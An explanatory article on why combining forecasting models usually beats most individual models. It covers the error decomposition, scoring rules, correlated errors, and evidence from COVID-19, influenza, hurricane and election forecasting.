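# Why Ensembles of Models Beat Most Individual Forecasting Models

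## How forecasts are combined, and why averaging reduces error

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, called its components, into one forecast. Weather services, public-health agencies and economists use ensembles because they tend to be more accurate than most of their components, and sometimes more accurate than all of them. This is possible even though an ensemble contains no information that its components lack and may include poor models. Part of the explanation is algebra that holds for any set of forecasts, and the rest depends on how the models' errors relate to one another.

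In *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found at an ox-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the animal's weight was very close to the truth. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), in which the economists John Bates and Clive Granger merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the merged set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. They weighted each set according to its past errors. The simpler rule is to give every component model equal weight, whatever its past accuracy.

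### Ways of combining

Suppose three models give point forecasts (single numbers) of 100, 100 and 160 for next week's hospital admissions. The ensemble can be their mean, 120, or their median, 100. The median stays at 100 however high the third forecast is, which protects it against a badly wrong model. But Wang and colleagues found little agreement in the literature on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

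Many models also give probabilities, often as quantiles. A forecast's 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below with 90% probability, and its 50% quantile is its median. An ensemble can combine these forecasts by taking the mean or median of the models' 5% quantiles, then of their 10% quantiles, and so on. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic, did this with 23 quantiles. Its ensemble took the mean at each level for the first few weeks and the median from late July 2020 (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*).

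The alternative is to average the probabilities that the components give for an outcome below a fixed value, say 150 admissions, and repeat this for every other value. When the components disagree, averaging probabilities produces a wider distribution than averaging quantiles.

Weather services also run one model many times from slightly different starting points. This single-model ensemble cannot correct a fault in the model itself.

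### Scoring a forecast

The usual penalty for a point forecast is squared error, the square of the distance between forecast and outcome. Doubling a miss from 10 to 20 raises the penalty from 100 to 400, so large misses dominate the average.

One way to check a probabilistic forecast is to measure its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside its stated interval. A good 95% interval covers about 95% of outcomes. Coverage alone is a weak test because a forecaster can raise it by widening every interval, so a score must also penalize width.

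The interval score does this. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width adds 20 to the score. The outcome lies 10 below the interval, and with α = 0.5 each unit of distance adds 4, so the penalty is 40 and the total is 60. The forecast was too high, so the 40 is a penalty for overprediction, although the paper labels it underprediction. With an outcome of 50, the score would have been 20. A narrower interval of 48 to 52 would have scored 4 with an outcome of 50, and 76 with an outcome of 30.

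The penalty rises steeply for intervals that claim more certainty. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, and every unit outside costs 40.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of all a forecast's intervals with the absolute error of its median:

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + the sum of (α/2 × interval score) over all K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. With no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error. The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

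### Better than the average component

"The ensemble wins" can mean that its error is smaller than the average of its components' errors, that it beats most of the components, or that it beats the best one. Only the first of these claims is a theorem.

The proof takes a few lines. Write m for the mean of the forecasts and y for the outcome. Each component's error splits into two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the outcome:

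x − y = (x − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the components. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what remains is

average of (x − y)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − y)²

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its components minus the spread of their forecasts around the ensemble's forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread "ambiguity", though it is now more commonly called diversity. The identity also holds with unequal weights if they add up to one.

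If the outcome is 100, the squared errors of the same three forecasts are 0, 0 and 3,600, so the average component error is 1,200. The forecasts are 20, 20 and 40 away from their mean of 120, so the diversity is (400 + 400 + 1,600) ÷ 3 = 800. The mean's squared error is 20² = 400, which equals the average component error minus the diversity (1,200 − 800). This is a third of the average component error, but two of the three forecasts and the median have no error at all.

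The median's success here is partly luck. If the forecasts were 100, 160 and 160 and the outcome were still 100, the median's squared error would be 3,600, compared with 1,600 for the mean and an average of 2,400 for the individual forecasts. The median does have a different guarantee, which is that it is always at least as close to the outcome as at least half of the forecasts. If the outcome is below the median, for example, every forecast at or above the median is no closer to the outcome than the median is.

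The diversity term in the identity can be computed before anyone knows the outcome. On the day of the forecast, it was already certain that the mean's error would be 800 lower than the average component's, but not whether the mean's error would be 4 or 4,000. Because the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the average component error must be at least as large as the diversity. Wide disagreement therefore means that the components have large errors on average, but close agreement doesn't mean that their errors are small, because they may all be wrong together. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks carry no more information than one.

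Extra diversity helps an ensemble only if diversity grows by more than the average error does. In the example, the forecast of 160 is the source of all the diversity but also of all the error, and an ensemble without it would have been perfect.

Rougier (2016), in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, shows that the mean forecast does no worse than the average component under any convex penalty, not just squared error. A penalty is convex if its value at the midpoint of two forecasts is never above the average of its values at the two forecasts. Absolute error is convex, and so is root mean squared error, the figure in most published tables. Rougier treats the result for root mean squared error as merely likely, but it follows from the triangle inequality. The interval score is convex in the two ends of the interval, so an ensemble that averages quantiles never has a worse weighted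 interval score (WIS) than its components have on average.

The guarantee fails for a penalty that only counts hits and misses, because that penalty is not convex. Suppose a hit is any forecast within 10 of the outcome, and the outcome is 100. Of two forecasts, 100 and 140, one is a hit, but their mean, 120, misses. Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that adding models that are all expected to be equally good always lowers an ensemble's average penalty if, and only if, the penalty is convex. Under other penalties, roughly, adding models keeps improving an ensemble if the models are good and keeps making it worse if they are bad.

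### Better than most, or all

Beating the average component can be easy, because a few terrible models raise the average error so much that most components may beat it too. Yet climate scientists have repeatedly found that the mean of their models is more accurate than nearly all of the individual models, and Rougier set out to explain why.

The explanation turns on scoring many outcomes instead of one. Suppose that each model has a constant bias, and that on top of it each forecast has a random error with variance σ², independent of the other models' random errors. Over many outcomes a model's mean squared error settles at its squared bias plus σ². Averaging k models averages their biases and divides the random part by k. Component i therefore matches or beats the mean only if

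(bias of i)² + σ² ≤ (average bias)² + σ²/k

Suppose σ = 1, k = 10, and every model has a bias of 0.5 in the same direction. Each model has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The mean forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, lower than that of any of the ten models. The biases don't cancel because they have the same sign, so the whole gain comes from averaging the random errors.

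Now suppose nine of the ten models have a bias of 2 and the tenth has none. The average bias is 1.8, so the mean forecast scores 1.8² + 0.1 = 3.34. That beats the nine biased models, which score 5 each, but is much worse than the unbiased one, which scores 1.

Whether the mean beats every model or only most of them depends on how large the biases are relative to σ, the size of the random errors. If every bias is smaller than σ, then with enough models and enough outcomes no model beats the mean. Rougier suggests that climate models roughly meet this condition because their builders tune them to reduce overall bias more than large local errors. A simulation with 42 models and only 22 outcomes supported the formula. Across 30 random sets of biases, all smaller than σ, the mean had at least a 94% chance of beating every model. When Rougier then raised every bias by σ, the mean usually lost to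 some models but still ranked well ahead of the middle one.

Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality*, reached a similar conclusion by using geometry to explain why the mean's error is often about 30% below that of the median component. Christiansen treated a model's forecasts of N outcomes as one point in N-dimensional space and the outcomes themselves as another, and assumed that the models and the outcome are all independent draws from the same distribution. When N is large, such points almost always lie at nearly the same distance from the centre of the distribution, and the lines from the centre to any two of them almost always meet at nearly a right angle. The mean of many models lies close to the centre, so the mean, a model and the outcome nearly form a right triangle with two equal sides and the right angle at the mean. The mean's error is the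 length of one of the equal sides, and the model's error is the length of the hypotenuse, which is √2 times as long. The mean's error is therefore about 29% smaller than the model's, and since this holds for nearly every model, the mean beats nearly all of them.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which other climate researchers criticised. James Annan, who had worked on the same problem earlier, called it "very strong (and generally false)" in the blog post *because the stakes are so low* (2018) and pointed out that the mean can do well without it. In *Comment on "Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality"*, Rougier (2018) returned to the condition on biases and argued that, with many outcomes, the mean should be expected to beat every model if the modellers have tuned more for overall bias than for large local errors. This explanation does not require reality to behave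 like one more model. In *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, Christiansen (2021) supports the assumption by citing several studies in which climate models' errors correlate at around 1/2, the value the assumption implies.

Annan and Christiansen also disagreed about the number of dimensions. Temperatures in neighbouring places move together, so thousands of points on a map may amount to only a few dozen independent outcomes, or fewer. Christiansen puts this number, the effective dimension, at about 25 to 100 for typical climate data; *because the stakes are so low* gives 3 to 11 for the ensemble in dispute. The number matters because, when it is low, some models will beat the mean by chance. Annan had plotted that chance in *when is mean better than all models* (2010). If models and outcome come from the same normal distribution, each model has about a 35% chance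 of beating the mean for a single outcome, 7% for ten independent outcomes and 1% for 25. In an ensemble of 45 models, about ten would beat the mean if the effective dimension were 3, and usually none would if it were 25.

The same post includes a sketch of what happens when the outcome lies far from all the models. Models that beat the mean lie inside a circle centred on the outcome and passing through the mean. If the outcome is close to the mean, the circle is small and holds few models. As the outcome moves away, the circle grows until its edge is almost a straight line through the middle of the ensemble, with nearly half of the models inside. So when all the models miss widely on the same side, the mean still has a lower error than the models do on average, but it beats only about half of them.

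### The floor that shared error sets

These cases differ mainly in how much error the components have in common. Take N unbiased models that are equally good, each with error variance s², and let the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of their mean's error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs², divided by N². That simplifies to

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

*On the Wisdom of Crowds of Economists* (2025) uses this model of equally correlated errors to study how fast averages of economists' forecasts improve as the number of forecasters grows. The bracket gives the share of a single model's error variance that remains after averaging:

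| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the models' errors are independent, adding models keeps reducing the ensemble's expected squared error toward zero. When the errors have correlation ρ, the ensemble's expected squared error can't fall below a fraction ρ of a single model's, however many models are added. The expected diversity, which the identity subtracts from the models' average error, is s² × (1 − ρ) × (1 − 1/N), so a high correlation leaves little to subtract.

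Christiansen's 30% reduction in error corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and an unlimited number of models. Half of the variance remains, so the root-mean-square error falls to √0.5, or about 0.71, of a single model's. The errors correlate at that level because every model misses the same random part of the outcome. Correlated random errors also reduce the benefit of averaging in Rougier's favourable case. With ρ = 0.5, the mean of the ten models with a bias of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.80 instead of 0.35, which is still lower than each model's 1.25, but by a much smaller margin.

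Any bias the models share adds further error. In the slides for a 2020 talk, *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, Christiansen writes the squared error of the mean forecast as the sum of three terms: the squared shared bias, the variance of the outcome, and the variance among models divided by the number of models. Adding models reduces only the third term.

In practice, forecasts are almost always positively correlated, "and often highly so", writes J. Scott Armstrong, a researcher on forecasting methods, in *Combining Forecasts*. Wang and colleagues attribute this to forecasters mostly training similar methods on overlapping data. Armstrong advises combining forecasts that rest on different data or different methods. According to the formula, averaging ten equally good models whose errors correlate at 0.4 leaves 46% of a single model's error variance. At a correlation of 0.5, more than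 50% remains however many models are averaged.

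## Real-time records in disease, weather and election forecasting

The mathematics does not determine how large the errors of working models are or how similar those errors are. The best evidence comes from projects that collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score them later. Researchers who test a combination on old data can keep trying models and weights until something works, but they cannot do this with forecasts recorded in advance. Real-time records also include the late data, revised counts and missing submissions that forecasters face in practice.

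### Deaths from COVID-19

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few private individuals sent it forecasts every week, and the CDC used the Hub's ensemble in its public communications. Cramer and colleagues scored the forecasts of weekly reported deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead and covered the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the country. The overall scores include only the states, because the much larger national counts would have dominated the average.

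A model entered the comparison if its team had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, including two that the Hub made. One was the ensemble, which began in June 2020 and gave every eligible model equal weight. It also included models whose teams submitted too rarely to enter the comparison; in 2021, teams submitted forecasts from about 41 models a week. The Hub's other model was a deliberately simple baseline. Its median forecast for each of the next four weeks was the latest week's death count, and its uncertainty was based on past week-to-week changes.

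Teams skipped different weeks and states, so a plain average of scores would have favoured models that skipped the hard ones. The study therefore used relative WIS, which takes the ratio of each pair of models' scores on only the forecasts both made. It then combines these ratios and rescales them so that the baseline scores 1.

The ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline, and the two best of the 26 submitted models scored 0.63 and 0.64. But the ensemble predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, as the models generally did. Its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts was in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models did better. That put it near the middle of the field, as expected when most component models err in the same direction. Its worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts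 was in mid-January 2021, when nine of 26 did better.

The median relative WIS of the 26 submitted models is about 0.885, so the ensemble's error was 31% lower than the typical model's. This is close to the 30% reduction that Christiansen derived for the mean of many climate models, but it doesn't confirm the theory. Christiansen's figure is for root-mean-square error and assumes that the models and the outcome come from the same distribution, whereas the Hub mostly took medians of quantiles and scored them with the WIS. Although 17 of the 26 models beat the baseline, their mean score is 1.01, which is no better than the baseline, largely because one model scored 3.17.

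The ensemble's lead over the best submitted model, UMass-MechBayes, is much less secure, at 3% on relative WIS and about 1% on point forecast error. The evaluation covers thousands of forecasts per model, but errors are correlated across neighbouring states and successive weeks, which Cramer and colleagues say makes rigorous comparison difficult. An agency that had picked UMass-MechBayes at the start would have done about as well as with the ensemble. But it would have had to pick well, because the most accurate model changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next.

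Only the ensemble ranked in the top half of the models for more than 75% of its forecasts, yet it ranked first less often than any other model. A median always lies within the range of the component forecasts, so some component is usually closer to any given outcome, but which one varies. Every model in the comparison was best for some combination of place and week.

A model could also rank first often and still have a poor average. JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT tended to finish in either the top or bottom quarter because their intervals were often too narrow. PSI-DRAFT's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 34% of the time, and its relative WIS was 1.51.

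Many of the submitted models were overconfident, and their 95% intervals covered a median of about 78% of outcomes, compared with 90% for the ensemble. The ensemble took the median at each quantile level, which gives an interval of roughly typical width, so its better coverage probably came mostly from placing the interval better. UMass-MechBayes came slightly closer to the 95% target, with 93% coverage, but its 50% intervals were a little too wide and covered 56% of outcomes, compared with 53% for the ensemble.

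These averages don't show how forecasts performed when they mattered most. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at places and times in which deaths changed quickly. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. They covered at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but were very wide. The researchers warn against judging models on such periods alone, because this favors models that always predict dramatic change.

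The ensemble performed more consistently across locations than its component models, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its advantage over the baseline ranged from about 60% in New York to about 10% in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

It is less clear why the models missed turning points together. All but two of the submitted models used reported cases as an input, and only seven of the 28 in the comparison assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Either could have led the models to make the same errors. But the Hub accepted whatever teams chose to send, and it ran no trials that changed one feature of a model while keeping the rest fixed. Extra data did not clearly separate good models from bad ones either, since three of the seven best submitted models used nothing beyond the standard counts of cases,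 hospitalizations and deaths.

### Influenza and COVID-19 cases

The CDC has run a similar project for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Its ensemble has a good record, though a less impressive one than that of the COVID-19 death ensemble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. Excluding the baseline, the ensemble ranked second of 22 models in the first season and fifth of 17 in the second. The table compares these results with those for COVID-19 deaths and includes medians calculated from the published scores.

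| Relative WIS | Ensemble | Best other model | Median of other models | Ensemble's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.885 | 1st of 27 |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 2nd of 22 |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.835 | 5th of 17 |

The ensemble's error was 32% below the median model's in 2021–22 but only 8% below it in 2022–23. The gain is therefore not always about 30%, even for one disease and one way of combining models.

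The CDC would have done better in 2022–23 by following the previous season's winner, CMU-TimeSeries, which beat the ensemble in both seasons. But the 2022–23 winner, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had scored 1.02 the season before, slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble's performance varied less across places than any other model's, and in both seasons it ranked in the top half for nearly 80% of its forecasts.

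The influenza ensemble failed in the same situations as the COVID-19 ensemble. Influenza admissions climbed steeply in the autumn of 2022 and peaked in early December at 26,600 a week. In the ensemble's worst week that season, its four-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 15% of outcomes.

Later seasons were similar. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models. Only UMass-flusion did better, and it was also an average of several models. The ensemble's 50% intervals still missed the rise in November and the fall in January. For 2024–25, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a mean WIS of 140.8 for the influenza ensemble and 128.6 for the best model. Fewer teams forecast COVID-19 admissions that winter, and the ensemble did best, with 35.2 against 37.8 for the runner-up. In Delphi's own scoring of selected forecasters,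 scores often varied by more than their mean, so a few very bad forecasts could change such rankings.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons between 2014 and 2025 and found that the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts in every one. No single type of model consistently beat the others. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) examined forecasts from RespiCast, Europe's forecasting hub, for 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble outperformed the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds, though its prediction intervals tended to be too narrow.

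The Hub's ensemble for COVID-19 cases, as opposed to deaths, is the clearest example of an ensemble that ranked well but was still not good enough to use. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts sent to the Hub. Only seven models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline at state level, and only one model was better than the ensemble overall. But 95% intervals covered fewer than half of outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

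Deaths were probably easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks, so death models can use a rise in cases as an early signal. Case models had no comparable signal. They were also less independent than one would expect from their number. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared a set of case models and found that their errors fell into three groups, with correlations often above 0.95 within a group.

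LNQ-ens1, the model that beat the case ensemble, was itself an ensemble of three machine-learning models, which its team weighted by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so the model's record omits some of the hardest weeks to forecast. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from one of its component models, its data or the hand-set weights.

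### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters call a combination of several models a consensus. Some consensus forecasts are simple averages, while one, HCCA, weights its component models by past performance and tries to correct their biases. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use both consensus forecasts and individual models to prepare the official forecast.

The center measures accuracy as skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple model based on climatology and the storm's recent movement. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks over 2023–25. The three main consensus aids, which combine forecasts from several models, had the most skill. The best individual model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was one of their components and had about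 5% less skill at most lead times.

In the 2025 season alone, however, the official track forecasts beat all three consensus aids, and Google DeepMind's AI model slightly beat the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. At four and five days, the DeepMind model's skill was close to that of HCCA and the European model. During Hurricane Melissa, whose track the models disagreed about widely, the DeepMind model considerably outperformed every other individual model, according to a presentation by NOAA, the center's parent agency.

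DeepMind's winning forecast was itself an average of many runs of one system, since the center's report lists it as an "ensemble mean". The 2025 result therefore compares a single-model ensemble with combinations of different models, and provides little evidence on whether a single run would have beaten a consensus.

The mathematics of averaging allows a sufficiently good model to beat a combination. If two unbiased forecasts have errors that correlate at 0.5, their simple average has a higher expected squared error than the better forecast alone once the other's typical error is more than about 30% larger. DeepMind's lead in 2025 could have reflected such a gap or a favourable set of storms, since the Atlantic season had only 13 storms and the comparison left out the first two.

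DeepMind's hurricane model did well for a second season, which makes luck a weaker explanation. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that it had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model through 6 September 2026, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. But the HCCA consensus was more accurate than both for storm intensity, so the best approach depends on the quantity being forecast, even for the same storms.

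### Elections

Election forecasters have fewer outcomes to learn from, but they can combine unusually varied evidence. PollyVote, a project that Andreas Graefe, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues have worked on since 2004, averages forecasts within each method and then across methods. In *Combining forecasts: An application to elections* (2014), they applied this approach to polls, a betting market, expert judgement and statistical models for the six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2012. On average, the combined forecast was more accurate than any component method. Combining reduced error by 16% to 59% relative to the average individual forecast. The project existed for only the last three of these elections, so the combined forecasts for the first three are reconstructions.

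Averaging polls alone is less reliable because polls can share an error. Suppose ten polls each have a random error of about 3 points on a candidate's lead, and all ten also overstate the lead by 3 points because the same kinds of voters decline to answer. Their average has a random error of less than 1 point, but it still overstates the lead by 3 points. Averaging a hundred such polls would make the result look more precise without reducing the overstatement.

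The news site RealClearPolitics publishes a simple average of recent polls, and its final national average overstated the Democrat's margin in three successive presidential elections. In 2016 it had Hillary Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1, an error of 1.1 points. In 2020 it had Joe Biden ahead by 7.2, and he won by 4.5, an error of 2.7. In 2024 it had Kamala Harris ahead by 0.1, and she lost by 1.5, an error of 1.6.

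Errors in individual states can be much larger. In Wisconsin in 2016, the same site's average had Clinton ahead by 6.5 points, but Donald Trump won the state by less than one point. After the 2020 election, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that polls overstated the Democratic margin however pollsters contacted voters, so mixing telephone and online polls would not have removed the error.

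## Experiments that change which models are combined and how

Forecasting hubs keep every forecast that teams send them, so researchers can later combine the same forecasts in different ways. Any difference in score then comes from how the forecasts were combined, an effect that real-time records alone cannot isolate. However, the researchers already know the outcomes when they decide which combinations to try.

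### Equal weights and trained weights

Simple averages, which give good and bad models the same weight, often beat weighting schemes that should be superior, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. The approach that Bates and Granger began leads to a formula for the best weights, which uses the variance of each model's errors and the correlation between the errors of every pair of models. If the models are unbiased and these inputs are right, the weighted ensemble has an expected squared error no higher than that of equal weights or of the best single model.

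One explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights, and the estimates are wrong. Suppose two unbiased models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are about 55% and 45%, which give an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, so knowing the best weights reduces the variance by less than 1%. If a lucky run makes the better model look much better than it is, and it gets 70% of the weight, the variance rises to 0.598, about 9% worse than with equal weights. The problem grows with the number of models. To calculate the best weights for 28 models, forecasters have to estimate 28 variances and 378 correlations.

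Models that have been accurate may also not stay accurate. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) tested using only the model with the best record so far in each location, choosing from 60 models that forecast weekly US deaths. Over 74 weeks, the WIS of this method was 20% worse than that of the plain mean of all the models. In the second half of the period it was 30% worse, even though there was a longer record for choosing the model.

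Using past scores less aggressively worked better. When Taylor and Taylor weighted each model in inverse proportion to its past interval score, the ensemble beat the plain mean by 4% on WIS and by 12% on 95% intervals. The median, which ignores past scores, beat the mean by 7% and 8%. Neither rule was clearly better, and the weights may have benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the study used death counts as they stood in January 2022. The choice mattered much more for cumulative deaths, where the median's WIS was 43% better than the mean's, apparently because a few forecasts were wildly wrong, and the weighted averages did not fully remove their effect.

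Taylor and Taylor found that none of 27 individual models had a WIS within 49% of the median ensemble's. This is hard to reconcile with the Hub's own evaluation, in which Cramer and colleagues found one within 3%. The two studies covered different weeks and averaged scores differently, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, appear to show a clear advantage for weighting models. They used 22 models' four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly deaths in 49 states in 2021. In each state, they weighted each model by the product of two scores, one for how well its probabilities matched the outcomes and one for how narrow its distributions were. They then tested whether each state's outcomes were consistent with the probabilities from this weighted ensemble and from an equally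 weighted one. The test rejected the equally weighted ensemble in almost three quarters of the states and the weighted ensemble in none.

But the Hub's ensemble also gave models equal weights for most of that year, and the test rejected it in only 12 states. Its combined score in the study was 0.32, better than the weighted ensemble's 0.21 and the other equally weighted ensemble's 0.01. The two equally weighted ensembles differ mainly in that Colonna and colleagues averaged probabilities, while the Hub took the median of the quantiles. So equal weights probably appeared to fail mostly because averaging probabilities widens the distribution when models disagree. The weighted ensemble also had an advantage, because the study's formulas derive its weights from the same weeks used to test it.

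The Hub began making a trained ensemble, whose weights depend on past scores, in February 2021 and switched its main ensemble for deaths to trained weights that autumn. Evan Ray and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions in 2023. According to the summary of their result by Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, training worked well for deaths, where the component models were good and their accuracy was stable, but less well for cases, where the models' accuracy changed from week to week.

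Frutos and colleagues repeated the comparison for influenza admissions over three seasons. They set each model's weight in proportion to exp(−θ × relative WIS), with relative WIS measured over the previous two, four or six weeks. If θ is zero, all models have equal weight, and as θ grows, more of the weight goes to the models with the best recent scores. Each week they chose the θ that would have worked best over the same recent weeks, and they capped each model's weight at 30%. The table shows the WIS of each trained ensemble for national admissions, divided by the WIS of the equally weighted median. Values below 1 mean the trained ensemble did better.

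| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one trained ensemble beat equal weights in every season, but this is weak evidence that training helps. If six rules each had an even and independent chance of beating equal weights, at least one would do so in 98% of seasons, though the true figure is lower because these six are closely related. No rule beat equal weights in all three seasons, and the best one in 2024–25 had more than twice the error of equal weights two years earlier. An agency choosing in advance would have had no good way to pick the winner.

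The results are more encouraging for states and territories, where both rules that used two weeks of history beat equal weights in every season, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still suggest keeping the untrained median until one trained method proves consistently better.

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in Europe, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in five countries over 52 weeks. Each week, Becker and colleagues kept only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the past four weeks, with and without extra weight for the best of these. These ensembles mostly scored about the same as the median of all the models, and for deaths they scored worse more often than better. Cases in Poland were the one clear exception, and Becker and colleagues found nothing that set Poland apart.

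Ensembles might forecast better if their weights depended on the state of the epidemic. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, an ensemble that ranked its models according to how fast the disease was spreading beat standard ensembles. However, the outbreaks were all simulated in populations with no prior immunity.

### How many models, and how similar

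Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, tested how many models an ensemble needs. For COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths and for influenza admissions, they built every possible ensemble from pools of 7 to 11 models, up to 2,047 ensembles per pool. For flu-like illness, they sampled from the more than eight million possible ensembles of 23 models. They concluded that an ensemble needs more than three models to be reliably accurate and that further models help less and less. Becker and colleagues did the same with the European forecasts and found that the largest gains usually came between two and four models. Larger ensembles also varied less in accuracy, so it mattered less which models they contained. They advise hub organisers to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median.

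The formula for equally correlated errors gives a simple reason for this pattern. Averaging N equally good, unbiased models achieves a share 1 − 1/N of the reduction in error variance that an unlimited number would achieve. Four models provide 75% of the possible reduction and ten provide 90%. A higher correlation between the models' errors makes the possible reduction smaller but does not change these shares.

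Fox and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a small ensemble using scores from an earlier period. One picked the models with the best individual scores, and the other picked the group of models whose combined forecast had scored best. The appendix to *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* reports how these ensembles performed in a later period. For COVID-19 cases, ensembles of the best individual models matched or beat randomly chosen ensembles only 33% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Ensembles chosen as groups did so 71% of the time. For influenza admissions, the figures were 72% and 97%. Choosing groups rather than individuals improved scores by an average of 1% to 12%, depending on the dataset. Each of the five datasets had only one earlier and one later period, so there were only five trials, but choosing groups did better in all five.

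A good ensemble contains models that make different mistakes, but the Hub's case models often made the same ones. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of a subset of these models that had submitted forecasts for long enough.

The paper also calculates what the Hub could have gained from independent models. It assumes 28 unbiased models, each with 95% of the baseline's absolute error, and divides 0.95 by 28 to get an ensemble with about 3% of the baseline's error. This is a mistake, because averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N but their typical size only by √N. The correct figure is 0.95 ÷ √28, or about 18% of the baseline's error. Independent models would still have been very valuable, but the ensemble's error would have been about 5.3 times as large as the paper suggests.

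With a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives a remaining variance of 0.6 + 0.4/28 = 0.614. The square root is 0.78, so the average of 28 such models should have about 78% of a typical model's error. For the Hub's death forecasts, the ensemble's absolute error was 0.66 times the baseline's and the median model's was 0.87 times, so the ensemble had about 76% of the median model's error. The two percentages are close, but the correlation comes from case forecasts, and nobody has shown that errors were as correlated in the death forecasts. The formula also assumes unbiased, equally good models combined by a mean, while the Hub mostly used medians. The comparison shows only that a correlation of roughly 0.6 would be enough to explain the modest gain.

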